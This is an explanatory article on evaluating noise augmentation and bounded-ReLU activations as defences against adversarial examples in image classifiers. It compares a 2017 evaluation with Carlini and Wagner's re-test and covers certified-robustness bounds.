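# How to evaluate noise augmentation and activation changes as defences against adversarial examples

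## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers. An attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a cat photograph, and the model answers "dog" even though people still see a cat. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and they have proposed many defences. Two that recur are adding random noise to the training images and replacing the network's activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its signal. Both would be useful if they worked, because each takes only a few lines of code and adds very little computation to training.

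### What counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier receives an image $x$ as a list of $n$ pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every class $i$ it computes a score $Z_i(x)$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model's answer $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a measure of distance $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an image $x'$ that satisfies

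$$D(x,x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(x') \ne y.$$

Many papers also require that the model classified the original image correctly, and some count any change of answer as a success. The definition only works if a change within the budget doesn't alter the image's true class. With a large enough budget, an attacker could turn a 3 into an 8, and a model that then answers "8" would be correct.

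The budget is one part of the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only what they could easily replace, such as a key. They also insist that claims about a defence can't be tested without a stated threat model, because nobody can say which attack would refute them.

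### Distances and the usual budget

For images, $D$ is nearly always a norm of the difference $\delta = x' - x$. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which combines the changes to all the pixels. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited to $\epsilon$ in this norm can alter every pixel by up to $\epsilon$.

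The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136.

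A budget can be interpreted only if its norm is known. The usual L2 budget on the same photographs is 0.5, which is generally tighter than the L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), although the number is larger. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 covers an L2 distance of about 1.74. But an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

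A budget can be too large to be meaningful, whichever norm is used. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) object to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even 8/255 is unrealistically strong because simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of the resulting images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), who use these norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

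### Three attacks

Training a classifier adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss by adjusting the input $x$ while keeping $\theta$ fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, whether increasing its value raises or lowers the loss, and how quickly.

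The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The same paper explains why such small steps can do so much harm. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight.

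For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst change in the budget exactly. Deep networks are another matter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they bend considerably more along FGSM directions than along random ones, so the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. This is a good reason to recompute the gradient along the way, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does:

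$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Implementations also keep values in the valid pixel range and often start from a random point inside the budget.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, then tested it against several attacks with the same budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of the untouched images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

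The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen class $t$, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second shrinks as the logit of the target class rises relative to the largest other logit. The constant $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others, and with $\kappa = 0$ any margin is enough. The attack repeats the minimisation in a binary search for the smallest $c$ that still yields the target class. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and search over $w$, which can take any value. An untargeted version needs only a different $f$, which is lower when any other class's logit exceeds that of the correct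 class.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$, and the best found changes about three times smaller than the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used. Some of the weaker candidates have a gradient that is tiny near a confidently classified image and then grows steeply, so no single $c$ suits the whole search.

All three attacks need the model's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can build the adversarial example on another model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. This transfer attack often works because models trained on the same task tend to make the same mistakes, but it is a weaker test than attacking the target directly. Under seven-step PGD, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy in the white-box setting, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from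 a copy without any defensive training. An evaluator who ran only the last test would have concluded that the attack had little effect.

### Two ways to keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker makes the worst change allowed by the budget $\epsilon$. The minimal distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose minimal distortion is larger than $\epsilon$.

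Minimal distortion and robust accuracy can still give very different impressions of a defence. Suppose a defence raises the minimal distortion of every image from 0.005 to 0.02. A paper could truthfully advertise a fourfold improvement, but robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) would still be zero, as it was without the defence.

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a large network, because that would require a search through every allowed change. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.04 proves that the minimal distortion is at most 0.04, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is larger, since a better attack might succeed. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on both scores, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Averages can also mislead. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library whose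 "empirical robustness" metric averages the relative size of the change over successful attacks only. The metric leaves out images on which the attack failed, and an attack that makes larger changes than necessary makes the model look more robust than it is.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that makes results comparable by scoring every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The best models do much better than this average and than any model from 2017. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench lists one with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

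### Adding noise

Noise augmentation means training on copies of the data with random noise added, usually Gaussian. In symbols, the training procedure looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, who paired this method with a new activation function, give the intuition. A standard network can change its answer abruptly just beside a training image. Noisy copies with the same label spread the correct answer over the neighbourhood in many directions, and because Gaussian noise thins out with distance, the model learns to lose confidence gradually as it moves away.

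Noise augmentation adds noise only during training, so the finished model gives the same answer to the same image every time. Test-time noise is drawn afresh whenever someone uses the model, and is added to the input or inside the network. The two defences are easy to confuse because their names are similar and the same software can be used for both. The Gaussian augmentation tool that Nicolae and colleagues describe can produce extra training copies or add noise to an existing image. An attacker can compute the gradient of a fixed model directly, but a model with test-time noise changes from one query to the next. One form of test-time noise, randomised smoothing, also comes with a mathematical guarantee in the L2 norm, which noise augmentation alone does not provide.

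Adversarial training also adds altered images to the training data, but an attack chooses the alteration. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

At each training step, an attack such as PGD searches for the worst $\delta$ against the current model, and the model is then trained on the result. Noise augmentation replaces the maximum in this formula with an average over random changes.

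In high dimensions, the average effect of a perturbation is far smaller than the maximum. In the linear model above, random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ mostly cancel out, so the typical shift is proportional to $\sqrt n$, while an attacker can achieve one proportional to $n$. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that makes random noise roughly 55 times weaker than an attack with the same budget. Goodfellow and colleagues got results consistent with this when they trained networks on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.25. FGSM fooled an undefended network on 89.4% of the images, networks trained with two kinds of random noise on 86.2% and 90.4%, and an adversarially trained network on 17.9%. The experiment dates from 2014 and used only a one-step attack, so a stronger attack would probably fool the adversarially trained network more often, but the networks trained with noise did poorly even against this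 one.

Zantedeschi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that adversarial training makes a model robust to perturbations in only a few directions, usually one for each training image, while noise augmentation covers many.

### Changing the activation function

Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative signals into zero and passes positive ones unchanged, however large. Each layer feeds the next, so a small disturbance in the pixels can grow from layer to layer until it tips the final answer. Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed to curb this with a bounded ReLU, which has a ceiling $t$:

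$$f_t(z) = \min\big(\max(z,0),\,t\big).$$

Setting $t$ too low blocks useful signals and reduces the model's accuracy, while setting it too high makes the function behave like an ordinary ReLU. Between zero and $t$, the function passes changes on in full, so any protection it offers must come from units already at one of those limits.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a broader reason to change activations when they attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear models, and named ReLU as one cause. The 2019 finding that networks are highly nonlinear along FGSM directions weakens that explanation, but changing activations could still help. Researchers continue to propose such changes, now often as additions to adversarial training. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports gains at 8/255 under several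 attacks, including AutoAttack.

Another is MeanSparse, which inserts an operator next to the activation functions of an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The top model on RobustBench scored 73.71%. With MeanSparse added, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which looked like a new record. But RobustBench also lists an attack that used an approximate gradient for the new operator and lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. AutoAttack is a respected test and was run at a standard budget, but the score was still too high, so a high AutoAttack score alone doesn't show that a model is robust.

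## The 2017 defence of Gaussian noise and bounded ReLU, and its re-test

In 2017 two groups of researchers evaluated a defence that combines noise augmentation with bounded ReLU, and they reached opposite conclusions. Zantedeschi and colleagues, who designed it, presented it that November at a workshop on AI and security in Dallas as a method that needed little computation and outperformed rival defences. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked a copy of it and fooled it on every image they tried. Both groups may have measured correctly, since the first relied mostly on a fast, weak attack and on examples transferred from another network, while the second ran a strong attack directly on the defended network.

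### How the defence worked

Zantedeschi and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each training image and trained the network on the originals and copies. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the MNIST noise was heavy. They also gave the network a bounded ReLU with a ceiling of $t = 1$, and supported that choice with a bound on how far the network's output can move. The procedure takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't generate attacks.

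Zantedeschi and colleagues first tested bounded ReLU without Gaussian noise on two small MNIST networks. One was a plain network with three convolutional layers, and the other was a ResNet, in which a shortcut carries signals past some of the layers. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, bounded ReLU raised the plain network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%. Because the ResNet resisted attacks no better than the plain network, they used only the plain design for the remaining experiments. They therefore did not test whether bounded ReLU and Gaussian noise together help a ResNet.

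### The first evaluation

The 2017 paper gave most emphasis to its estimate of minimal distortion on MNIST. The test applied FGSM in small increments until the network's prediction changed, divided the size of the perturbation by the L2 norm of the image, and averaged the results. The undefended network scored 0.202, the network trained with noise 0.440, and the one with both noise and bounded ReLU 0.471. On this measure, an attacker needed about 2.3 times as much distortion to beat the full defence as to beat the undefended network. The best competing defence, virtual adversarial training, scored 0.308. It trains the network to keep its output stable in the direction where the output would otherwise change most.

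In the same experiment, Zantedeschi and colleagues report that the undefended network still had an accuracy of 52.07% after the attack, compared with 73.96% for the network with noise and 69.56% for the one with both changes. A search that continues until the answer changes should leave hardly any image correctly classified, so this one apparently stopped without success on about half the images even when there was no defence. That makes it a poor way to measure how much a defence adds.

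The failed attacks also make the averages harder to interpret. Zantedeschi and colleagues say only that they computed the average on "the available sample". The software library that Nicolae and colleagues later released excludes failed attacks from its version of the metric. If the 2017 calculation did the same, the undefended average covers roughly half of the images and the defended averages cover less than a third, and these may not be the same images or equally difficult ones.

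The results do not clearly favour the ceiling either. Adding it to the noise raised the distortion score from 0.440 to 0.471 but reduced accuracy by more than four percentage points. It also reduced the average distance between the adversarial examples and the nearest training image from 10.36 to 9.31, and higher was supposed to be better on this measure too.

How much these figures show depends on which attacks the researchers ran on the defended network itself. They reported white-box accuracy for two attacks. The first was FGSM, with budgets from 0.1 to 1, although they considered only those below 0.3 significant because larger changes are easy to detect. The second was a variant that adds a little random noise and then uses the rest of its budget on an FGSM step. They also showed example images for two slower attacks. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear model and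 steps towards the nearest point where the answer changes. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the most influential pixel by a fixed amount, recalculates which pixel is most influential, and repeats until the model gives a chosen wrong answer.

The Carlini–Wagner attack appeared only as a transfer. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, the slides of a talk they gave two weeks after the workshop, describe it as "strongest to date". Their paper had also argued that a good defence should withstand the strongest attack achievable in practice. But they generated the Carlini–Wagner examples on an undefended ResNet and then showed them to the defended network, and they did the same with the other attacks in their transfer tables. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

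| Data and network | FGSM | Noise, then FGSM | DeepFool | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, undefended | 94.46 | 40.70 | 92.95 | 97.95 | 93.10 |
| MNIST, noise | 98.47 | 80.25 | 97.84 | 98.96 | 97.87 |
| MNIST, noise and bounded ReLU | 98.08 | 75.50 | 98.00 | 98.88 | 98.03 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 51.55 | 57.22 | 77.76 | 76.85 | 77.79 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 59.96 | 71.93 | 76.80 | 76.45 | 76.61 |
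| CIFAR-10, noise and bounded ReLU | 55.65 | 69.43 | 74.97 | 74.73 | 74.78 |

On MNIST, the defence improved accuracy in every column, but the gain was large only for noise followed by FGSM. Feature squeezing, a simpler method that here reduced every pixel to black or white, did even better in that column, with 91.09% accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. Noise helped against both versions of FGSM, but under DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner the undefended network did better than all six defended networks in the comparison, including those with rival defences. Adding bounded ReLU to the noise-trained network lowered its accuracy in all five CIFAR-10 columns.

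The defended CIFAR-10 networks' small deficit most likely reflects accuracy lost on normal images because of noise and clipping, rather than greater vulnerability to attack. DeepFool, JSMA and the usual form of Carlini–Wagner stop once they have fooled the network they are working on. A change that only just pushes an image across the ResNet's decision boundary, the border between the inputs it assigns to different classes, may not push it across another network's. The undefended network scored between 76.85% and 77.79% under all three attacks, and the defended ones varied even less. The transferred examples therefore most likely did very little, and the scores mostly reflect each network's ordinary accuracy. If so, the three columns contain almost no information about security.

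The paper's experiments show how much weaker a transferred attack can be. FGSM at a budget of 0.1 reduced the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 73.88% when the researchers used that network's own gradients, but only to 94.46% when they used the ResNet's. In their comparison of architectures, every network was also most vulnerable to examples built on itself. They still had a reason to include transfers, since earlier work had found that black-box attacks sometimes do better than white-box ones.

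An attacker without access to the defended network can train a copy of the defence, which is a better option than using an undefended ResNet. Carlini and Wagner did this against MagNet, another defence in the same paper. MagNet detects suspicious images and repairs the rest with auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct normal images. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 auto-encoders and searched for images that fooled all of them by some margin. At least 99% of these images also fooled the original defence, whose auto-encoders they had not used.

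### The re-test

Carlini and Wagner couldn't obtain the source code for the noise and bounded ReLU defence, so they rebuilt it from the published description, with the same noise levels and ReLU ceiling. They then ran their existing L2 attack on it without modification. For each of the first 1,000 test images, they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose it.

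The attack succeeded on 100% of the images, with or without the defence. The mean L2 distortion was:

| Network | MNIST | Change | CIFAR-10 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 2.04 | | 0.56 | |
| Bounded ReLU only | 2.14 | +5% | 0.58 | +4% |
| Noise only | 2.66 | +30% | 0.66 | +18% |
| Noise and bounded ReLU | 2.58 | +26% | 0.67 | +20% |

Nearly all the gain comes from the noise. Bounded ReLU adds 4% or 5% when used alone. Combined with noise it makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly reduces the distortion on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner concluded that it doesn't help a network already trained with noise. (They give the gain of the full defence on MNIST as 30%, but their figures for it work out at 26%.)

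If the attacker spread the changes evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by about 2.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 before the undefended network gave the chosen wrong answer. For the defended network, each value would change by about 3.1.

The defended networks had learned to cope with random noise three to four times as large, in L2 norm, as the adversarial perturbations that fooled them. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on $n$ pixels has a typical L2 norm of $\sigma\sqrt n$. For the training noise, this is about 8.4 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10 before clipping to the valid range.

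Carlini and Wagner add that adversarial training of the kind Mądry and colleagues use increases the distortion significantly more than the noise defence does. This reverses the ranking in the first evaluation, where adversarial training scored 0.226, barely above the undefended 0.202. But Zantedeschi and colleagues had tested a weak version of adversarial training, which used examples from one-step FGSM. Their talk summarises the procedure as training, attacking and retraining, so the network did not face fresh multi-step attacks throughout its training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states that training on one-step attacks doesn't make a model more robust in the white-box setting.

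### How far to trust the re-test

Carlini and Wagner's re-implementation of the defence may differ from the original. They describe training on images with freshly drawn noise in place of the clean ones, whereas Zantedeschi and colleagues kept the clean images and added ten noisy copies of each. Fresh noise gives the network more varied training images, so this difference seems unlikely to have weakened the defence, but neither paper tested that. Carlini and Wagner published their code, so others can check their version.

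The re-test also used only one attack and one norm. That is enough to refute a claim of robustness, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. But it doesn't show how the defence would score under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the mean L2 distortion doesn't give robust accuracy at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 mean of 0.67 is above that budget, but some images may need much less distortion than the mean. The re-test also used random targets, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can choose the nearest wrong class, which will usually take a smaller change than the ones in the table.

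The size of the improvement is less certain than the 100% success rate. In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked undefended CIFAR-10 networks as baselines for two other defences. The mean distortions were only 0.30 and 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the undefended network here. Although the networks probably had different designs, these baselines differed from one another by more than the 0.11 that the full defence added. Several training runs with and without the defence would show how much of the 20% gain is real, but Carlini and Wagner give only one figure for each version.

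### Why the verdicts differ

Let $d$ be the true minimal distortion of an image and $a$ the distortion at which some attack succeeds. Because $a$ is only an upper bound on $d$, we can write $a = s\,d$, where $s \ge 1$ measures how wasteful the attack is. An ideal attack has $s = 1$, and an attack that finds a change twice as large as necessary has $s = 2$. Comparing a defended network with an undefended one on the same image gives

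$$\frac{a_{\text{defended}}}{a_{\text{undefended}}} = \frac{s_{\text{defended}}}{s_{\text{undefended}}}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{defended}}}{d_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

The left-hand side is what an experiment measures. The last fraction is the real improvement, and the one before it is the change in the attack's wastefulness. A defence can raise the measured ratio by moving adversarial examples further away or by making the attack worse at finding close ones. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies at distance 1 from an image both with and without the defence. If FGSM finds one at distance 2 on the undefended network and at distance 4 on the defended one, the measured robustness doubles even though the nearest adversarial example is no further away.

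There are good reasons to suspect that something like this happened with the noise defence. FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, and noise augmentation is designed to flatten the loss around that image, so the gradient there may be a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example. FGSM also moves every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that matter little, which makes the L2 norm used in the score larger than necessary. Neither 2017 paper measured how much each of these effects contributed.

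Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM needs more distortion than JSMA and that DeepFool's approximation is more accurate. FGSM's advantage was speed. They describe the Carlini–Wagner attack as computationally demanding. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports that two years later it was still the state of the art for finding small L2 changes, but still needed many iterations. The extra computation is worthwhile when estimating minimal distortion, because an attack that stops early or searches badly overestimates it and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

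The gap between the two evaluations' MNIST ratios, about 2.3 in the first and 1.3 in the second, fits this account, but it doesn't measure the error in the first figure. The first study divided each change by the norm of the image and counted any misclassification as a success, while the second measured absolute L2 distance and required a specific wrong class. Taking ratios cancels the units but not the difference in goals. The two groups also trained different networks, and the first average may leave out the images on which FGSM failed. Isolating the effect of the attack would require running both attacks on the same networks and images, with the same goal and norm.

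The ratio of 1.3 is only an estimate, because the Carlini–Wagner distortions are upper bounds too, though probably much tighter ones. A better attack might lower the figure for either network. The real gain would be smaller than 1.3 if the defended network's figure fell by a larger proportion, and larger if the undefended network's did. The re-test does establish that every image tested has an adversarial example, at an average distance no greater than the one in the table, and no result from a weaker attack can overturn that for those networks.

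The first evaluation was fairly thorough for its time. It covered two datasets, five attacks and four rival defences, and considered attackers with full access to the model. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, calls the field before 2018 "rather immature" and says he won't complain about the defences he broke then. The missing experiment has since become much easier to run. The library of Nicolae and colleagues, who include all three people who proposed the defence, offers Gaussian augmentation, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so a developer can train a network with noise and then attack that same network directly.

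## What mathematical bounds and certificates establish

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a network, so claiming that the network withstands every change within a budget requires a proof. Zantedeschi and colleagues offered a short proof for bounded ReLU. Their inequality is correct, but it holds for almost every classifier and doesn't rule out any adversarial examples. Stronger proofs exist, including one that uses Gaussian noise. That proof applies to a classifier that takes a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of each image, which a network trained on noise doesn't do by itself.

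### The bound for bounded ReLU

Let $F(x)$ be the list of a network's outputs for an image $x$, and let $\delta$ be a change to the image. For a network with ordinary ReLU, the 2017 paper starts from a known inequality,

$$\|F(x)-F(x+\delta)\| \le M\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $M$ is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For bounded ReLU with ceiling $t$, the paper gives instead

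$$\|F(x)-F(x+\delta)\| \le t\,\|\mathbf 1\|,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector with a one for each output. Zantedeschi and colleagues call this bound tighter when $t$ is small enough, and they stress that it doesn't depend on the weights that the network has learned.

The inequality follows from the ceiling, because an output that lies between 0 and $t$ cannot change by more than $t$. With ten classes and $t = 1$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ in the L2 norm.

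A label can flip when the outputs change by far less than the bound allows. If the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, an attacker who swaps them makes the answer wrong while moving the outputs by about 0.003, roughly a thousandth of the bound.

The result doesn't depend on the ceiling. The network's softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 whatever the activation function, so an undefended ReLU network satisfies the same inequality with $t = 1$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the Euclidean distance between two softmax outputs is at most $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ for any network.

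More fundamentally, the right-hand side does not contain $\delta$, so the inequality covers changes of any size, including replacing a cat photograph with a dog photograph. If it guaranteed that the label stayed the same, the network would have to give every image the same label. A bound of this form therefore cannot certify a useful classifier, however small $t$ is.

The Lipschitz bound shrinks as the input change gets smaller, which a robustness guarantee must do. With $M = 100$, it is the tighter of the two bounds for every change shorter than about 0.03. It also holds for bounded ReLU, because ReLU and bounded ReLU both have slopes of 0 or 1 and so never increase the distance between two inputs. A ceiling on activations may still help in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

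### Comparing the change with the margin

A bound on how far the outputs can move becomes useful once we compare it with the gap between the top two scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed for this purpose, set out the argument. Let $F(x)$ now be the class scores before the softmax, let $y$ be the predicted class, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for the whole network in the L2 norm. The margin is

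$$\gamma(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} F_j(x),$$

and no change shorter than

$$r(x) = \frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the answer. The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the case in which the leading score falls while its rival rises by the same amount. This radius is a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer on a given input. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.5, for example, it is about 0.35.

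The same comparison shows that the bounded-ReLU inequality is far from guaranteeing an unchanged prediction. If the outputs could move by 3.16, the margin would have to exceed 4.47 to rule out a flip, but two outputs between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

A large margin does not protect a network if $L$ is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer ResNet around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A network built to have $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

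For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a quick estimate of $L$, but it is usually far too high. If each of twenty layers can double the distance between two inputs, the product is above one million, even if no pair of images has its distance doubled by all twenty. The resulting certificates are correct, but the radii they guarantee are close to zero. Designers therefore constrain the weights so that no layer can increase a distance, and train with a loss that rewards large margins. Computing the certificate then takes only one ordinary pass through the network. Attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

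One can also verify a trained network exactly, by either finding a change within the budget that alters its answer or proving that none exists. This could in principle work for networks that use bounded ReLU, because bounded ReLU is the difference of two ordinary ReLUs, one of them shifted by $t$. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the computation can become impractical as the network gets larger.

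A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable within a certified radius, but that answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Errors in the software that computes a certificate can also make it invalid. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, an established method for training and certifying networks. Brau and colleagues report that in one of these demonstrations, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A subtler error comes from the power method, a common way to estimate how much a layer can stretch distances. The estimate approaches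 the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates $L$ and overstates every radius.

### What accuracy under noise implies

Noise augmentation comes with no inequality of its own, but the simplest kind of classifier shows how much protection we can infer from accuracy under noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, work through the linear case with two classes, where the answer depends on the sign of $w^\top x + b$. The decision boundary is flat, and the image lies at a distance

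$$m = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

from it. Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the image in many directions at once, but only the movement towards the boundary matters. That movement is $w^\top\varepsilon/\|w\|_2$, a single Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is also $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The noise causes an error when it carries the image more than $m$ the wrong way, so

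$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary reaches it with a step of length $m$, and the slightest further push changes the answer every time.

For an error rate of 1%, $m$ must be about $2.33\,\sigma$. With the noise levels of the 2017 defence, this gives:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
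|---|---:|---:|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Typical L2 length of the noise | 8.4 | 2.77 |
| Distance to the boundary for 1% error | 0.70 | 0.12 |

A linear MNIST classifier could correctly classify 99% of noisy copies of an image when the noise has length 8.4, and still fail against a deliberate change one-twelfth as long. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of noise length to deliberate change is about 24. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of input values.

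Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% moves the boundary only from $2.33\,\sigma$ to $3.72\,\sigma$ away. Once the boundary is a few standard deviations away, the network makes almost no mistakes on the noisy copies that it could learn from. In Carlini and Wagner's re-test, noise alone raised the mean distortion by 0.62 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10, about two standard deviations of the training noise in both cases. The linear case suggests improvements of this size, though the match may be a coincidence.

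Real networks have curved decision boundaries, and *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives bounds that depend on the curvature. When the boundary is flat enough, random noise must still be roughly $\sqrt n$ times as long as the worst-case change to change the predicted class, where $n$ is the number of input values. This explains why a network can tolerate heavy noise and remain easy to attack.

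Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a result that holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $p$ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an image that the network gets wrong. For $p$ = 1% and the MNIST noise, this distance is again 0.70. Errors under noise therefore imply that adversarial examples are close to typical noisy images, so a defence that leaves many such errors can't be very robust around those images.

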